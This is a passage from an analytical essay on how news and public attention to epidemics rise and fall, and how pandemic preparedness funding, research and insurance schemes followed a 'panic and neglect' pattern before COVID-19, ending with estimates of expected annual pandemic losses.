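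In Downs's model, interest falls mainly because people find out what they would have to give up to solve the problem. In Hilgartner and Bosk's, it can fall even when the problem hasn't changed, because something else has happened. Nisbet and Huge give an example from September 2000, when campaigners found that taco shells contained traces of StarLink, a genetically modified corn that American regulators had approved only as animal feed. Food companies recalled millions of boxes, and press coverage of plant biotechnology reached a record. Yet the coverage was still modest compared with that of other science and food stories of the time, and polls found little public concern. Nisbet and Huge attribute this partly to timing, because the discovery came during a very close presidential election that ended in a dispute over Florida's votes.

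Harjuniemi interviewed 18 Finnish journalists in April and May 2022, and their accounts of covering COVID-19 included both boredom and competition. They worked for the largest daily newspaper, the public broadcaster, a commercial television channel, two tabloids and a regional news service. In 2020 the pandemic dominated their newsrooms' work. One managing editor estimated that it made up half of everything they produced, and even lifestyle reporters wrote about symptoms. An editor-in-chief recalled that everyone was "damn tired" of it by the time people came back from their summer holidays in 2021. Researchers call this issue fatigue, in which reporters run out of new angles and sources, and they and their audience begin to lose interest.

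Some of the journalists seem to have tired of the subject before their readers did. Late in 2021 one of them offered an editor a story about the first Finnish cases of the omicron variant. The editor replied that no one cared, but the story was among the most read for five days. Several news organisations had stopped emphasising daily infection numbers that autumn. One managing editor said that readers were still following the numbers closely and that this was perhaps one reason for dropping them, which Harjuniemi takes as an attempt to reduce fear. But a tabloid editor said readers had gradually lost interest in the numbers, so it isn't clear from the interviews whether journalists or readers lost interest first.

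Two of the journalists said that COVID-19 had practically ended as a Finnish news story on 24 February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, although people were still dying of it. The war took reporters away from the domestic desk as well as the foreign one. One of the journalists thought it "really stupid" that the Finnish media could apparently have only one main topic at a time. This fits Hilgartner and Bosk's account of competition for limited space, though newsrooms can also run short of staff.

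It is hard to tell from these interviews how much each cause mattered. Vaccines had made the disease less dangerous for most people, and omicron caused fewer deaths than earlier variants, so editors had good reasons to cut back even if they weren't tired. The journalists were also interviewed two or three months into a war that was filling their working days, so they may have overestimated its effect. One editor-in-chief later called the cuts of autumn 2021 "wide-eyed hopefulness", because the newsroom had to expand its coverage again when omicron spread.

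### Coverage of six diseases

Shih and colleagues applied Downs's model to *New York Times* coverage of three diseases: mad cow disease, West Nile virus and avian flu. The paper printed more stories when officials identified new cases or took action, but the pattern over time differed for each disease. Its journalists consistently covered the response and the consequences, while their attention to other themes varied. *Framing public epidemic hazards* (2008), a blog post about the study, notes that epidemic coverage lacked the "maintenance" stage, a period of fairly steady reporting that researchers had found in coverage of environmental issues. The study looked at only one newspaper, and it could not compare avian flu's decline with the other two because avian flu was still in an early phase with high media interest. Still, the missing stage suggests that newspaper coverage of an epidemic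 depends heavily on having a new event to report.

According to *Major Infection Events Over 5 Years*, news coverage of the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic peaked at 12 times its normal level around the end of April, when the outbreak was in Mexico and people were speculating about whether it would spread. WHO declared a pandemic about six weeks later. When a second wave arrived in the autumn, the media paid the disease little attention, and public interest peaked far lower than in April, when the peak had been 5.7 times as high. Some of this decline was reasonable because people knew much more about the virus by then, but the autumn was also when many of them needed to know what to do about it.

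The same pandemic produced different patterns of attention in different countries. *COVID-19 Discourse on Twitter in Four Asian Countries* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports that Oh, Hove and colleagues compared South Korean and American newspapers over the same seven months and found five phases of rising or falling attention in South Korea and two in the United States. Downs was describing American public life, and he attributed the enthusiasm of his second stage to a particularly American optimism. It is therefore unsurprising that the two countries differed, but the difference means that the virus alone does not determine the shape of the cycle.

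In 2014, the strongest trigger for public attention to Ebola was the first American case. The first reports from Guinea in March produced only a small rise in web searches. WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern in August, but worldwide searches peaked when news of the American case broke at the end of September. In October they were 76 times higher than in March, according to *Assessing Ebola-related web search behaviour*.

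With Zika, by contrast, Americans paid most attention when officials raised the alarm. The number of US newspaper stories rose almost 90-fold between the start of 2016 and the middle of February, according to *Self-regulation of emotional responses to Zika*, and WHO declared a PHEIC on 1 February. *Zika Virus–Related News Coverage and Online Behavior, United States, Guatemala, and Brazil* (Southwell, Dolina and colleagues, 2016) suggests that announcements by health authorities help to drive peaks in coverage. This explanation fits Zika better than Ebola, for which a single patient in the United States had more effect on online searches worldwide than WHO's declaration did. One possible reason for the difference is that journalists were already linking Zika to brain damage in babies, which made the official alarm more frightening.

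### Zika, television and Wikipedia

The most detailed test of what people paid attention to during an outbreak also concerns Zika. *The impact of news exposure on collective attention in the United States* (Tizzoni, Panisson and colleagues, 2020) compared daily US visits to 128 Wikipedia pages about Zika in 2016 with nearly 24,000 mentions of Zika on American television, more than 112,000 online news articles and the weekly number of new cases reported by the CDC.

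Page views followed news coverage much more closely than they followed new cases. The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two series rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means no straight-line relation. Page views had a correlation of 0.80 with television coverage, 0.74 with online news and −0.15 with new cases. The last figure is not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a value at least as far from zero about a quarter of the time. News coverage had almost no correlation with cases either (0.04 for television).

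Views peaked at the beginning of February, when the WHO and CDC issued alerts, and had a smaller peak in August during the Olympic Games in Rio de Janeiro. New cases in the American outbreak rose until late August or early September, about seven months after views peaked.

People in different states also read about Zika at the same times, although the mosquitoes that carry it live mainly in the South. Every state's page views had a correlation of at least 0.88 with the national figures. When Tizzoni and colleagues modeled each state's weekly views, national television coverage alone accounted for about 61 percent of the variation. This rose to 76 percent when they added online news and included past coverage, with an effect that faded over about two weeks. The state's own case numbers gave worse predictions than guessing the average every week.

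Tizzoni and colleagues conclude that the news was probably the main driver of attention. That is plausible, but correlations cannot establish it. Editors can see what people are looking up and may assign more stories about it, and a WHO announcement can draw reporters and readers to the subject on the same day. The researchers tested whether past values of each series helped to predict the others. News coverage and page views each helped to predict the other, which leaves open which one drove the other. Past case counts did not help to predict either.

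The weak correlation with cases doesn't show that Americans were foolish or indifferent. Someone who read in February that Zika could harm an unborn child had no need to read the same page again in August, and anyone planning a pregnancy or a trip benefits more from learning early. Reading also reflected local danger to some extent, since people in cities on Florida's east coast read the most about Zika relative to their other use of Wikipedia. Also, r measures only timing. It would still be 0.80 if Americans had read half as many pages every day, so it can't show whether they gave Zika too much attention or too little.

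Most people infected with Zika had mild symptoms or none, which probably also made interest fade faster. Tizzoni and colleagues expect that a more contagious virus with more obvious symptoms could hold public attention longer, though they think news coverage would still be the main influence on that attention.

### Stages found afterwards

Hardly any pattern of news coverage would count against Downs's model, because its stages can last any length of time and the final one allows for revivals. A disease that stays in the news for years may be in a very long second or third stage, and one that returns to the news every summer may be having revivals. The stages are therefore easy to find in a graph of coverage once an outbreak is over.

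Park and colleagues' study of COVID-19 is an example of this problem. They collected about 3.4 million tweets in Korean, Farsi, Vietnamese and Hindi from the first three months of 2020 and divided the period into phases based on sudden rises in the number of tweets. They did at least fix the rule in advance, using how fast tweets had increased when each country announced its first case. The phases did not match those governments declared, and each country had several peaks. They interpreted the peaks as several issue-attention cycles and as support for the theory. But Downs described a single long rise and decline, in which the public slowly learns what a solution would cost. Several bursts of tweets in three months could just as well be reactions to several pieces of news.

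A stricter test of Downs's theory would check whether stories about the costs and sacrifices of a solution became common before interest declined. Ophir (2018), in *Spreading News*, shows that researchers can do this kind of analysis of news coverage on a large scale. He studied 5,006 articles on H1N1, Ebola and Zika in leading American newspapers and found the same three themes, which he called pandemic, scientific and social, in the coverage of all three diseases. For Zika, the emphasis moved from science at the start to social disruption around the Olympics. This looks more like Hilgartner and Bosk's model, in which a problem keeps public attention by being redefined, than like the public gradually realising what mosquito control would cost.

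News organisations did not move on quickly from AIDS. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, asked how the media could keep treating a problem as important for years, when most critics described their attention as short-lived. AIDS kept spreading, so journalists continued to have new developments to report.

### What stays after attention falls

Downs's claim about lasting effects is easier to check than his stages. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) lists 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between March 1933 and mid-1982. It classifies them by policy area, such as defence, health or transport, and by whether they created a new body, replaced an old one or abolished it. In almost every area, the changes clearly peaked in at least one decade.

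They compared this with public opinion in 79 Gallup polls that had asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of the 12 areas people mentioned, government reorganisation peaked in the same decade as public concern. In four it peaked in the decade after, and in social welfare it peaked first. Officials were therefore often still setting up and reorganising agencies after public interest had peaked.

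Peters and Hogwood also compared five areas before and after their peak decade and found an average of 66 percent more activity afterwards. They took this as support for Downs, but it is weaker than it sounds. One of the five was education, which by their own count peaked in the 1970s, the last decade they covered, so there was no later decade to compare. They left out housing, which peaked in the 1940s and averaged about 16 changes per decade afterwards, the same as in the 1930s. Their "1930s" also begin in 1933 and their "1970s" run to mid-1982, which gives the later period extra years.

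Peters and Hogwood counted changes to agencies, not how long each agency lasted, and many of the changes were replacements. In commerce, for example, the New Deal created many new bodies in the 1930s, and 76 percent of the changes in the 1940s replaced existing ones. They suggest that governments that do a lot in a hurry make mistakes they later have to fix. If so, an agency's disappearance after an outbreak does not necessarily mean that a government has lost interest, since another body may have taken over its work.

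Outbreaks may not behave like the problems in Downs's article. Peters and Hogwood separate cycles that start with an outside crisis from those that start with politicians' priorities, and remark that attention to the Second World War could not be expected to fade because people were bored with it. Decades are also a very coarse unit for measuring attention to a disease that may be in the news for ten weeks. The histories of particular outbreaks are more helpful. The National Institute of Health lasted long after the parrot fever panic that helped to create it, and the treaty rules that countries adopted after SARS were still in use for Ebola in 2026.

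An agency can survive without enough money to do its job. Downs's example of persistence was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the federal government set up for the War on Poverty. It still existed in 1972, but its programmes had far less money than they needed to reduce poverty decisively. Congress replaced the office in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981.

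## Panic and neglect in budgets and research

Preparedness costs money every year, including years without an outbreak. "Panic and neglect" is a pattern of funding that comes during an outbreak and shrinks or disappears afterwards. *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), a report by the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, describes it as throwing money at a serious outbreak and then failing to fund preparedness "when the news headlines move on".

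The World Bank had set up the working group, and the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, helped to spread the phrase. In April 2017 he told a conference in Oxford that the pattern every time was "panic, neglect, panic, neglect" (Edwards 2017, *Pandemic response a cycle of 'panic and neglect,' says World Bank president*). A month later *Financing of international collective action for epidemic and pandemic preparedness* used almost the same words. So did the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent panel of experts, in September 2019 (CIDRAP, *Experts detail global pandemic readiness gaps, offer steps*). Jonas (2014), an economist at the bank, had already described the pattern in foreign aid. Money for disease control in developing countries rose when people worried about influenza in 2006 and 2009, and fell when they stopped worrying.

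Most of these people were asking for money, and Kim was looking for donors to a new fund. They may still be right, but people who want bigger budgets have a reason to measure every decline from the highest peak. Julie Gerberding, a former director of the CDC, thought the phrase was not always accurate. In the National Academies' *Exploring Lessons Learned from a Century of Outbreaks* (2019), she describes intense planning and investment that give way to inattention, which need not involve panic.

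"Panic and neglect" describes funding, while Downs's issue-attention cycle describes public interest. Downs thought that agencies and programmes would usually outlast the public's enthusiasm and that effort would stay above its original level, but "panic, neglect, panic, neglect" suggests a return to the starting point. Downs also thought the public loses interest partly because it learns how expensive a solution would be. Cost is a less convincing explanation for pandemics, because the working group estimated that better preparedness might cost less than $1 per person per year in countries with a reasonably good health system.

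### Fear and apathy

*Fear, Apathy, and the Ebola Crisis* (Price-Smith and Porreca, 2016) describes a fear/apathy cycle in which officials and the public swing between overreacting to an epidemic and assuming that the next one will be trivial. The paper attributes this cycle to psychology: people judge a danger by the examples that come to mind, and they think only about the best or worst outcome while ignoring how likely each is. For example, earlier Ebola outbreaks had ended quickly, so WHO officials may have expected the same in 2014.

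As evidence, Price-Smith and Porreca counted newspaper articles in a large database. They found 801 on SARS in 2003 and 2004, and 11 in 2005. For Ebola, they found 19 from 1995 to February 2014 and 972 afterwards. The real totals must be far higher, since Ebola was famous in the 1990s, so these counts show the direction of change but not its size. They also warn that a cycle in news and research does not prove one in policy, and they leave that test to others.

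The response to SARS suggests that an outbreak can lead to lasting changes in law without a similar increase in funding. Governments revised the International Health Regulations after SARS, but rich countries did not pay for much better laboratories and clinics in poor ones. The revised treaty was still in force in 2017, by which time 37 countries had completed an outside assessment of their preparedness. Only two had used the results to work out what the improvements would cost, according to the World Bank's *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017).

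Fear and apathy can occur at the same time. In 2020, health policy researcher Ashley Fox observed that some people were panic buying while others were calling COVID-19 a hoax. Budgets are easier to track than public mood because each year has a single figure.

### American preparedness grants

The budgets of two American grant programmes fell between the aftermath of the 2001 anthrax attacks and the eve of COVID-19. One programme pays 62 state, territorial and local health departments for things like laboratories and disease investigators. Its budget fell from $940 million in the 2002 fiscal year, the peak reported by HSToday, to $675 million in 2019, according to Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Cooperative Agreement*. The budget of the other, which helps hospitals prepare for disasters, fell from $515 million in 2004 to about $265 million in 2019.

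These figures understate the decline because prices rose. The US consumer price index averaged 179.9 in 2002 and 255.7 in 2019, so goods that cost $1 in 2002 cost about $1.42 in 2019. To buy what $940 million had bought in 2002, the health departments would have needed about $1.34 billion in 2019. They got $675 million, roughly half that amount.

| Grants | Peak | 2019 | Fall in cash | Peak in 2019 dollars | Fall after inflation |
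|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and local health departments | $940 million (2002) | $675 million | 28% | $1,336 million | 49% |
| Hospitals | $515 million (2004) | $265 million | 49% | $697 million | 62% |

Trust for America's Health, which campaigns for public health funding, wrote that funding for the first programme had fallen by "about one-third" since 2002. That figure is closer to the fall before adjusting for inflation than to the fall after it.

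The decline after 2002 was arguably not all neglect, because that year was unusual. Some decline was reasonable, since a health department that has just bought laboratory equipment does not need to buy it again the next year. The CDC's evaluations also found that grant recipients had recently improved in nearly all of the high-priority areas. In the hospital programme, the number of facilities in regional partnerships rose by 92 percent after 2012, to 31,000. But joining a partnership does not give a hospital more beds or masks, and a federal analysis found that the cuts had slowed progress and made it hard to sustain.

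The timing of the cuts is harder to defend. Trust for America's Health's *Hospital Preparedness Program* charts the yearly awards to hospitals, excluding emergency supplements. The awards started at $125 million in 2002, rose to $498 million in 2003 and then mostly declined. They increased slightly during the 2009 influenza pandemic, from $362 million to $391 million. The largest cut, from $332 million to $229 million, came in the 2014 fiscal year, just before Ebola reached a hospital in Dallas. Congress then approved about $5.4 billion in emergency money for Ebola, but the regular awards stayed at $229 million through 2017.

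In 2016, the federal government took $44 million from preparedness grants to state and local health departments and spent it on its own response to the Zika outbreak. Health departments lost money for staff and training during the kind of emergency the grants were supposed to prepare them for. Trust for America's Health points out that money arriving after an emergency cannot easily repair such a cut, because departments need years to train people and build working relationships.

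States did not make up the difference. The median state spent $33.50 per person on public health in 2015, almost the same as in 2008, although prices had risen.

### Money for research

Research funding followed the headlines even more closely. *Keep focus on emerging infections, Disease X* (2020) reports figures from G-FINDER, a survey of research funding by the think tank Policy Cures Research. Funding for Ebola research rose from $178 million in 2014 to $594 million in 2015, when the West African epidemic was at its worst, and was about $360 million by 2018. Zika research received $6 million in 2015 and $243 million in 2017. Research on coronaviruses, including SARS and MERS, received $41 million in 2018, about a ninth of the amount for Ebola.

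The survey has no coronavirus figures from before 2016, so it cannot show how far funding fell after SARS. It also misses some spending by countries such as China and Brazil, which share less information. Even so, missing data can't easily explain the gap between Ebola and coronavirus funding unless those countries were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on coronaviruses.

The number of scientific papers on SARS also fell after its 2004 peak, but not to zero. Zhang and colleagues found 5,685 papers, the first from 2003. Excluding the peak year, the average was about 310 a year through 2019. Some of these were probably about MERS and mentioned SARS for comparison, but research on SARS clearly continued after the outbreak ended.

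The US National Institutes of Health provided $685 million for coronavirus research between 2003 and early February 2020, according to Public Citizen's *Blind Spot*. That was roughly $40 million a year, or about a tenth of one percent of the agency's annual budget, which had reached about $41 billion by 2020. This was enough to keep some university laboratories working, but vaccine development costs much more, especially once a company has to run large trials.

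### The SARS vaccine

The vaccine company Chiron began work on a SARS vaccine in 2003, at its own financial risk. It already had a partnership with a high-security laboratory at the University of Marburg in Germany, so its researchers could start immediately. In 2004 the US government awarded about $100 million in grants for SARS research. It also signed three contracts for vaccines and one for an antibody treatment, but funded these contracts for only four years.

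Chiron's SARS programme ended in August 2009, when its government grant ran out and the disease had been gone for about five years. An executive at Novartis, which had bought Chiron, gave this account at a 2015 workshop, and the National Academies' *Rapid Medical Countermeasure Response to Infectious Diseases* (2016) records it. A smaller company, Sarepta, took a SARS drug through animal studies and applied to test it in people, but by then the epidemic had waned and the money had gone.

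Each decision made sense for the people making it. Staff who worked on a SARS vaccine could not also work on the next influenza vaccine, which had a market. Regulators had less reason to accept a vaccine's risks once nobody was catching the disease, and without an outbreak, no company could show that its vaccine prevented SARS in people. A government's interests differ from a company's because the government would bear much of the cost if a related virus appeared.

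It is hard to say how much a finished SARS vaccine would have helped in 2020. It might not have protected people against COVID-19, and a government scientist at the workshop thought the field was not ready to make a vaccine against all coronaviruses. But a tested SARS vaccine would at least have given researchers safety data and manufacturing experience. Basic research progressed more than the Novartis executive implied in saying that a decade of coronavirus vaccine development had arguably been lost. Scientists who kept working on MERS learned how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that produces the best immune response, and Moderna and Pfizer used the technique in their COVID-19 vaccines.

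### Changes that lasted

Panic sometimes leads to lasting investments and reforms. New Zealand passed a new Health Act in 1920 after reviewing its experience of the 1918 influenza pandemic. The best examples from this century are in East Asia.

Taiwan had a serious SARS outbreak in 2003, with infections spreading inside hospitals. The next year it set up a national command centre so that one group of officials could direct the response to an epidemic. On 31 December 2019, the day China's first reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan reached WHO, Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from the city to check passengers. Taiwan ended 2020 with seven COVID-19 deaths in a population of more than 23 million. The command centre was not the only reason, because Taiwan is an island and could close its borders more easily than most countries. But Taiwan had kept the system for 16 years, even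 though it had no other epidemic on the scale of SARS in that time.

South Korea changed its infectious disease law in 2015, during its MERS outbreak, to let investigators trace patients' movements through phone and payment records. It also created a faster way to approve diagnostic tests in an emergency. Regulators approved the first commercial COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, when the country had fewer than 20 known cases. South Korea's example is weaker evidence than Taiwan's that reforms last, because its laws were less than five years old.

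South Korea and Taiwan probably differed from the United States partly because their people had seen these diseases spread through their own hospitals. The United States had two MERS cases, and neither patient infected anyone else there. But direct experience of an outbreak does not preserve every kind of attention. China had more SARS cases than any other country, yet its output of SARS research declined steadily after the outbreak.

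American biodefence also left lasting institutions. A 2006 law created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies. In 2017 BARDA agreed to cover 80 percent of the cost of developing antibodies it selected from the company Regeneron, and in February 2020 the two announced a partnership to make antibodies against COVID-19. The same law authorised $824 million a year for state preparedness grants and $474 million for hospital grants. Congress is not obliged to provide the full amount authorised, and in 2019 it provided $675 million for the state grants and $265 million for the hospital grants. The agency and the law survived, but the grants lost much of their value. It was easier to end a foreign programme with no permanent agency behind it, such as PREDICT, the US-funded survey of animal viruses, whose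 second five-year term ended in September 2019.

Governments and charities created the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in response to a failure during the West African Ebola epidemic. A promising vaccine already existed in 2014, but the small company that had bought the rights from the Canadian government for about $200,000 had not completed basic safety trials. CEPI was meant to pay for this kind of work before an outbreak. By the end of 2019, companies were involved in six clinical trials of coronavirus vaccines or treatments, all with public support. Three were testing MERS vaccines with CEPI's help, and one of these vaccines was made with the method Oxford researchers later used for a COVID-19 vaccine.

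The Ebola vaccine was a lasting result. About 350,000 people in Guinea and DR Congo had received it as an experimental product by the end of the 2018–20 epidemic, and European and American regulators approved it in late 2019. It works against the Zaire species of the virus, which caused the epidemic in West Africa. It was therefore not approved for use against the Bundibugyo species in 2026.

### A cycle or a higher level that erodes?

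Most of the evidence from before 2020 suggests that each alarm raised funding to a new level, which then gradually declined, rather than setting off a true cycle in which funding fell back to about where it started. American hospital grants began after the anthrax attacks, and in 2019 they were still about 30 percent above their first-year level after inflation, although far below their peak. Ebola research had about twice as much money in 2018 as in 2014. Jonas's chart of foreign aid, which has separate rises in 2006 and 2009, looks more like a cycle.

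The gain can still erode almost entirely if the next emergency is far enough away. The 2019 hospital awards bought about a third of what the 2003 awards had bought, which amounts to losing half their value every ten years. If that continued, a quarter would be left after 20 years and only about 6 percent after 41 years, the gap between the influenza pandemics that began in 1968 and 2009.

Some of this erosion happens without a vote to cut anything, because inflation reduces what a programme can buy if its budget stays the same. Staff, training and supplies need new money each year, while laws and vaccine approvals remain in force without it. This may explain why much of what lasted was a law, an agency or a product, and why many of the complaints were about people and equipment. There are exceptions, since Taiwan kept a working system and many countries' treaty commitments had little effect.

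Both descriptions may also overstate what the panic achieved. In *Ebola and the production of neglect*, Nunes argues that the spectacle around Ebola led mostly to short-term crisis management while deeper neglect continued. About 40,000 children under five died in Sierra Leone in 2013, the year before Ebola became an international emergency, but nobody declared an emergency over those deaths. On this view, heavy spending on an outbreak can coexist with neglect of the clinics that would have noticed it sooner. A graph of total spending would not show this, because it does not separate emergency treatment centres from permanent clinics.

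### Why pandemic insurance did not help

The World Bank tried to break the cycle of panic and neglect with insurance. In January 2015 its president, Jim Yong Kim, called the world "dangerously unprepared" and proposed that governments, insurers and donors build a new system together, according to the World Bank's *Kim outlines vision for private, public sectors to work together* (2015). The bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016, mainly to arrange money before an outbreak so that poor countries would not have to wait for frightened donors.

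Investors bought $320 million of bonds from the World Bank in 2017. They received regular interest and would get their money back after three years if no qualifying outbreak occurred. If one did, they would lose some or all of it, and the bank would send the money to affected countries. Similar contracts called swaps added $105 million, bringing the maximum payout to $425 million. Germany and Japan paid for the insurance. A separate cash fund could help with outbreaks that did not qualify for an insurance payout.

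Those conditions were the main problem. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) explains that the bank could not consider a payout until 12 weeks after an outbreak began. At least two countries each had to have 20 deaths, and cases had to be growing fast enough. By late July 2019 Ebola had killed about 1,700 people in DR Congo but only a few in neighbouring Uganda, so the insurance paid nothing. The cash fund gave $61.4 million towards the response to two Ebola outbreaks in DR Congo, but it did not need the bonds to do so.

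The insurance paid out once, for COVID-19. On 27 April 2020 the facility allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. Its rules allowed no payment before 9 April. Waiting can be very expensive. WHO's estimate of the cost of controlling the 2014 Ebola outbreak rose from $5 million in the first month to $71 million three months later, and to $490 million one month after that.

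The facility was also expensive. One estimate put its premiums and fees at $39 million a year and its expected payouts at $20 million. Insurance normally costs more than it is expected to pay out, because the buyer is also paying to avoid a sudden large loss. That can be worthwhile if enough money arrives quickly, but the facility's payout was small and slow to arrive. Looser conditions would have made payouts more likely, but investors would then have wanted more interest.

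Even if the facility had paid out faster, most of the problem would have remained. It funded responses to outbreaks, and the bank itself had said in 2016 that it was no substitute for investing in preparedness. A country could not use it to employ laboratory staff between outbreaks. The International Working Group on Financing Preparedness proposed a second version, in which countries that invested in preparedness would pay less towards their premiums. This would have given governments a financial reason to prepare, though voters would still have given them little credit for it.

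The facility also depended on donors, whose interest faded, as it usually does. Kim said 15 had been interested when he first described the idea, but only Japan and Germany were left by April 2017. The bank shelved its plans for a second round of bonds in 2020 and closed the facility on 30 April 2021. In May 2026 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) still warned that investment had not kept up with the risk.

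## Whether the risk was neglected before 2020

Preparedness budgets shrank between outbreaks, but a budget can shrink and still be big enough. Neglect means spending or effort below what the expected harm and the available remedies would justify. Little attention is therefore not always neglect, because the danger may be small or there may be nothing useful to do about it. The charge that the world neglected pandemics before COVID-19 rests on four claims:

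1. Experts and governments knew about the danger.
2. The expected harm was large.
3. Spending was far below that harm.
4. Useful measures were available at an affordable price.

Well before COVID-19, critics said that pandemic risk was being neglected. In February 2018 Gavin Yamey, a professor of global health at Duke University, complained in the Center for Policy Impact's *Penny-wise, pandemic-foolish* that the United States was about to let $600 million in funding to fight outbreaks abroad lapse. Congress had approved the money during the West African Ebola epidemic, and Yamey compared letting it lapse to disconnecting a smoke alarm just after it has helped you escape a fire. The CDC reportedly planned to scale back its work in 39 of the 49 countries where it was using the money, including China.

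### Warnings about bat coronaviruses

Scientists had warned about coronaviruses in particular. After SARS, researchers found related viruses in horseshoe bats, and Wang, Shi and colleagues wrote in *Review of Bats and SARS* (2006) that other bat coronaviruses could therefore cause future outbreaks. In 2007 microbiologists in Hong Kong wrote that the large reservoir of SARS-like viruses in these bats, together with the custom of eating exotic mammals in southern China, was "a time bomb". They thought SARS or another new virus might emerge from animals or from a laboratory, and wanted people to prepare.

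The best-known warning came from a laboratory experiment reported in *A SARS-like cluster of circulating bat coronaviruses shows potential for human emergence* (Menachery, Yount and Debbink, 2015). The researchers reconstructed a bat virus called SHC014 from its genetic sequence. It could enter human cells through the same molecule as the SARS virus, grew as well as that virus in cells from human lungs, and also multiplied well in animals. Treatments developed against SARS did not stop it. Ralph Baric, the project's senior scientist, said in a news release from the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health (2015) that the question was "when", not "if", one of these viruses would cause an outbreak.

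According to the same release, nobody knew whether SHC014 could spread from person to person, as it would have to do to cause a pandemic. Baric also had a stake in the matter, because the US government had suspended some experiments that might make dangerous viruses more dangerous, and he was arguing for more research on bat viruses instead of new limits. Officials therefore had some reason to discount his warning, though that doesn't make it wrong.

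These warnings identified a type of virus and a likely source, but not the probability of an outbreak. Shi (2013) wrote in *Emerging infectious diseases associated with bat viruses* that the threat these viruses posed to public health was still largely unknown. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2017) reported in *Discovery of a rich gene pool of bat SARS-related coronaviruses* that five years of sampling in one cave in Yunnan, China, had yielded 11 new strains, but this did not settle how great the threat was. A finance ministry that read all of this work would have learned that a new coronavirus outbreak was possible, but not whether to expect one in ten years or in 200.

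About three months before COVID-19, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board gave a broader warning in *A World at Risk* (2019). The report described "a very real threat" of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 percent of the world economy. It concluded that the world was not prepared and that governments "continue to neglect" preparedness. WHO and the World Bank had set up the board in 2018, and its members included former heads of government and agency chiefs.

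The board's warning covered any deadly virus that spreads through the air, whether it came from nature, an accident or an attack, but it did not forecast COVID-19. The board estimated the death toll by scaling up the 1918 influenza pandemic to today's population, and a Project Syndicate article about the findings opened with an imaginary influenza pandemic. By late 2019, governments knew about the general danger of a pandemic, and specialists knew that a coronavirus could cause one.

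### Expected annual loss

To compare a rare disaster with an everyday problem, economists calculate an expected annual loss. They multiply the chance of the disaster in the coming year by the damage it would do, and add up the results for disasters of different sizes. For example, a pandemic that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would kill 30 million people adds 300,000 deaths a year to the expected loss, even though in most years no one dies in such a pandemic. Insurers use the same method to set flood premiums.

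The estimate that Yamey and others relied on comes from *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) and covers only influenza. The three researchers started with six moderate pandemics since the 1700s, each of which killed between 0.03 and 0.08 percent of the world's population, equivalent to roughly two to six million people today. The 1918 pandemic was almost the only evidence on severe pandemics, so they used an insurance industry model that estimated the chance of another on that scale at 0.5 to 1 percent a year. They then fitted a curve that gives, for every level of severity, the yearly chance of a pandemic at least that bad. The area under this curve is the expected number of deaths, about 720,000 a year.

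Severe pandemics account for about 95 percent of these expected deaths, at 0.93 a year per 10,000 people compared with 0.05 for moderate ones. The figure for severe pandemics depends on how often something like the 1918 pandemic happens, and the historical record since 1700 contains one example.

Fan and colleagues put a dollar value on the deaths using studies of how much money people want for accepting a slightly higher risk of dying, such as extra pay for a dangerous job. Together with lost income, the deaths came to about $500 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of global income. Earlier studies that counted only lost income had estimated about $80 billion. The other $420 billion or so is the value of the lives, an average of about $580,000 per death.

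That average hides large differences, because the method puts a higher value on a life in a rich country than in a poor one. Lower-middle-income countries have 390,000 of the expected deaths and high-income countries only 28,000. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that such valuations are controversial but say their main findings held under other assumptions. Their estimate leaves out the suffering of people who fall ill and recover. It also covers only influenza, so it probably understates total pandemic risk and can't show how dangerous coronaviruses were.

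Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, instead looked at epidemics of many diseases over four centuries. They measured each epidemic's intensity as the share of the world's population it killed per year. They used 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 to estimate how intensity varies, leaving out later ones because vaccines and modern treatments had changed the course of many of them. They then combined this pattern with the number of epidemics that began in each year from 2000 to 2019.

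| Event at least as intense as | Deaths per year at today's population | Average wait | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, by recorded deaths | 2.5 million | 59 years | 82% |
| COVID-19 with eight times the deaths | 20 million | 209 years | 38% |
| The 1918 influenza pandemic | 43 million | 400 years | 22% |

The 38 percent figure is the chance of living through a pandemic eight times as intense as COVID-19, although the paper's summary gives it as the chance of one "similar to COVID-19". Some models suggested that COVID-19 would have been roughly that intense in some countries without lockdowns and other measures. For a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 actually was, the waiting time of 59 years implies a chance of about 16 percent per decade.

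The estimates depend on the assumption that a new epidemic today is as likely to be intense as one in the time of plague and cholera. Modern hospitals and vaccines should make an intense epidemic less likely, while air travel may make it more likely. The published margins of error, such as 55 to 64 years for COVID-19, mostly reflect possible mistakes in the historical death counts and do not include this uncertainty. Marani and colleagues also estimate that environmental change could triple the rate at which new diseases emerge in the coming decades, which would roughly triple the yearly chances.

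In their data, the chance of an epidemic falls slowly as intensity rises. Among the worst epidemics, doubling the intensity lowers the chance of an epidemic at least that intense by only about 40 percent. The curve they fitted falls so slowly that it has no finite average, so anyone calculating an expected loss from it must first choose a worst case. Making that worst case ten times worse would nearly double the expected loss.

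The two studies also give different estimates of how likely an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza is. Marani and colleagues put the yearly chance at 0.25 percent for any disease, while the insurance model behind the $500 billion figure gives 0.5 to 1 percent for influenza alone. If 0.25 percent is right, the expected loss from severe influenza could be a quarter to a half of what Fan and colleagues calculated, which would still be more than $100 billion a year.

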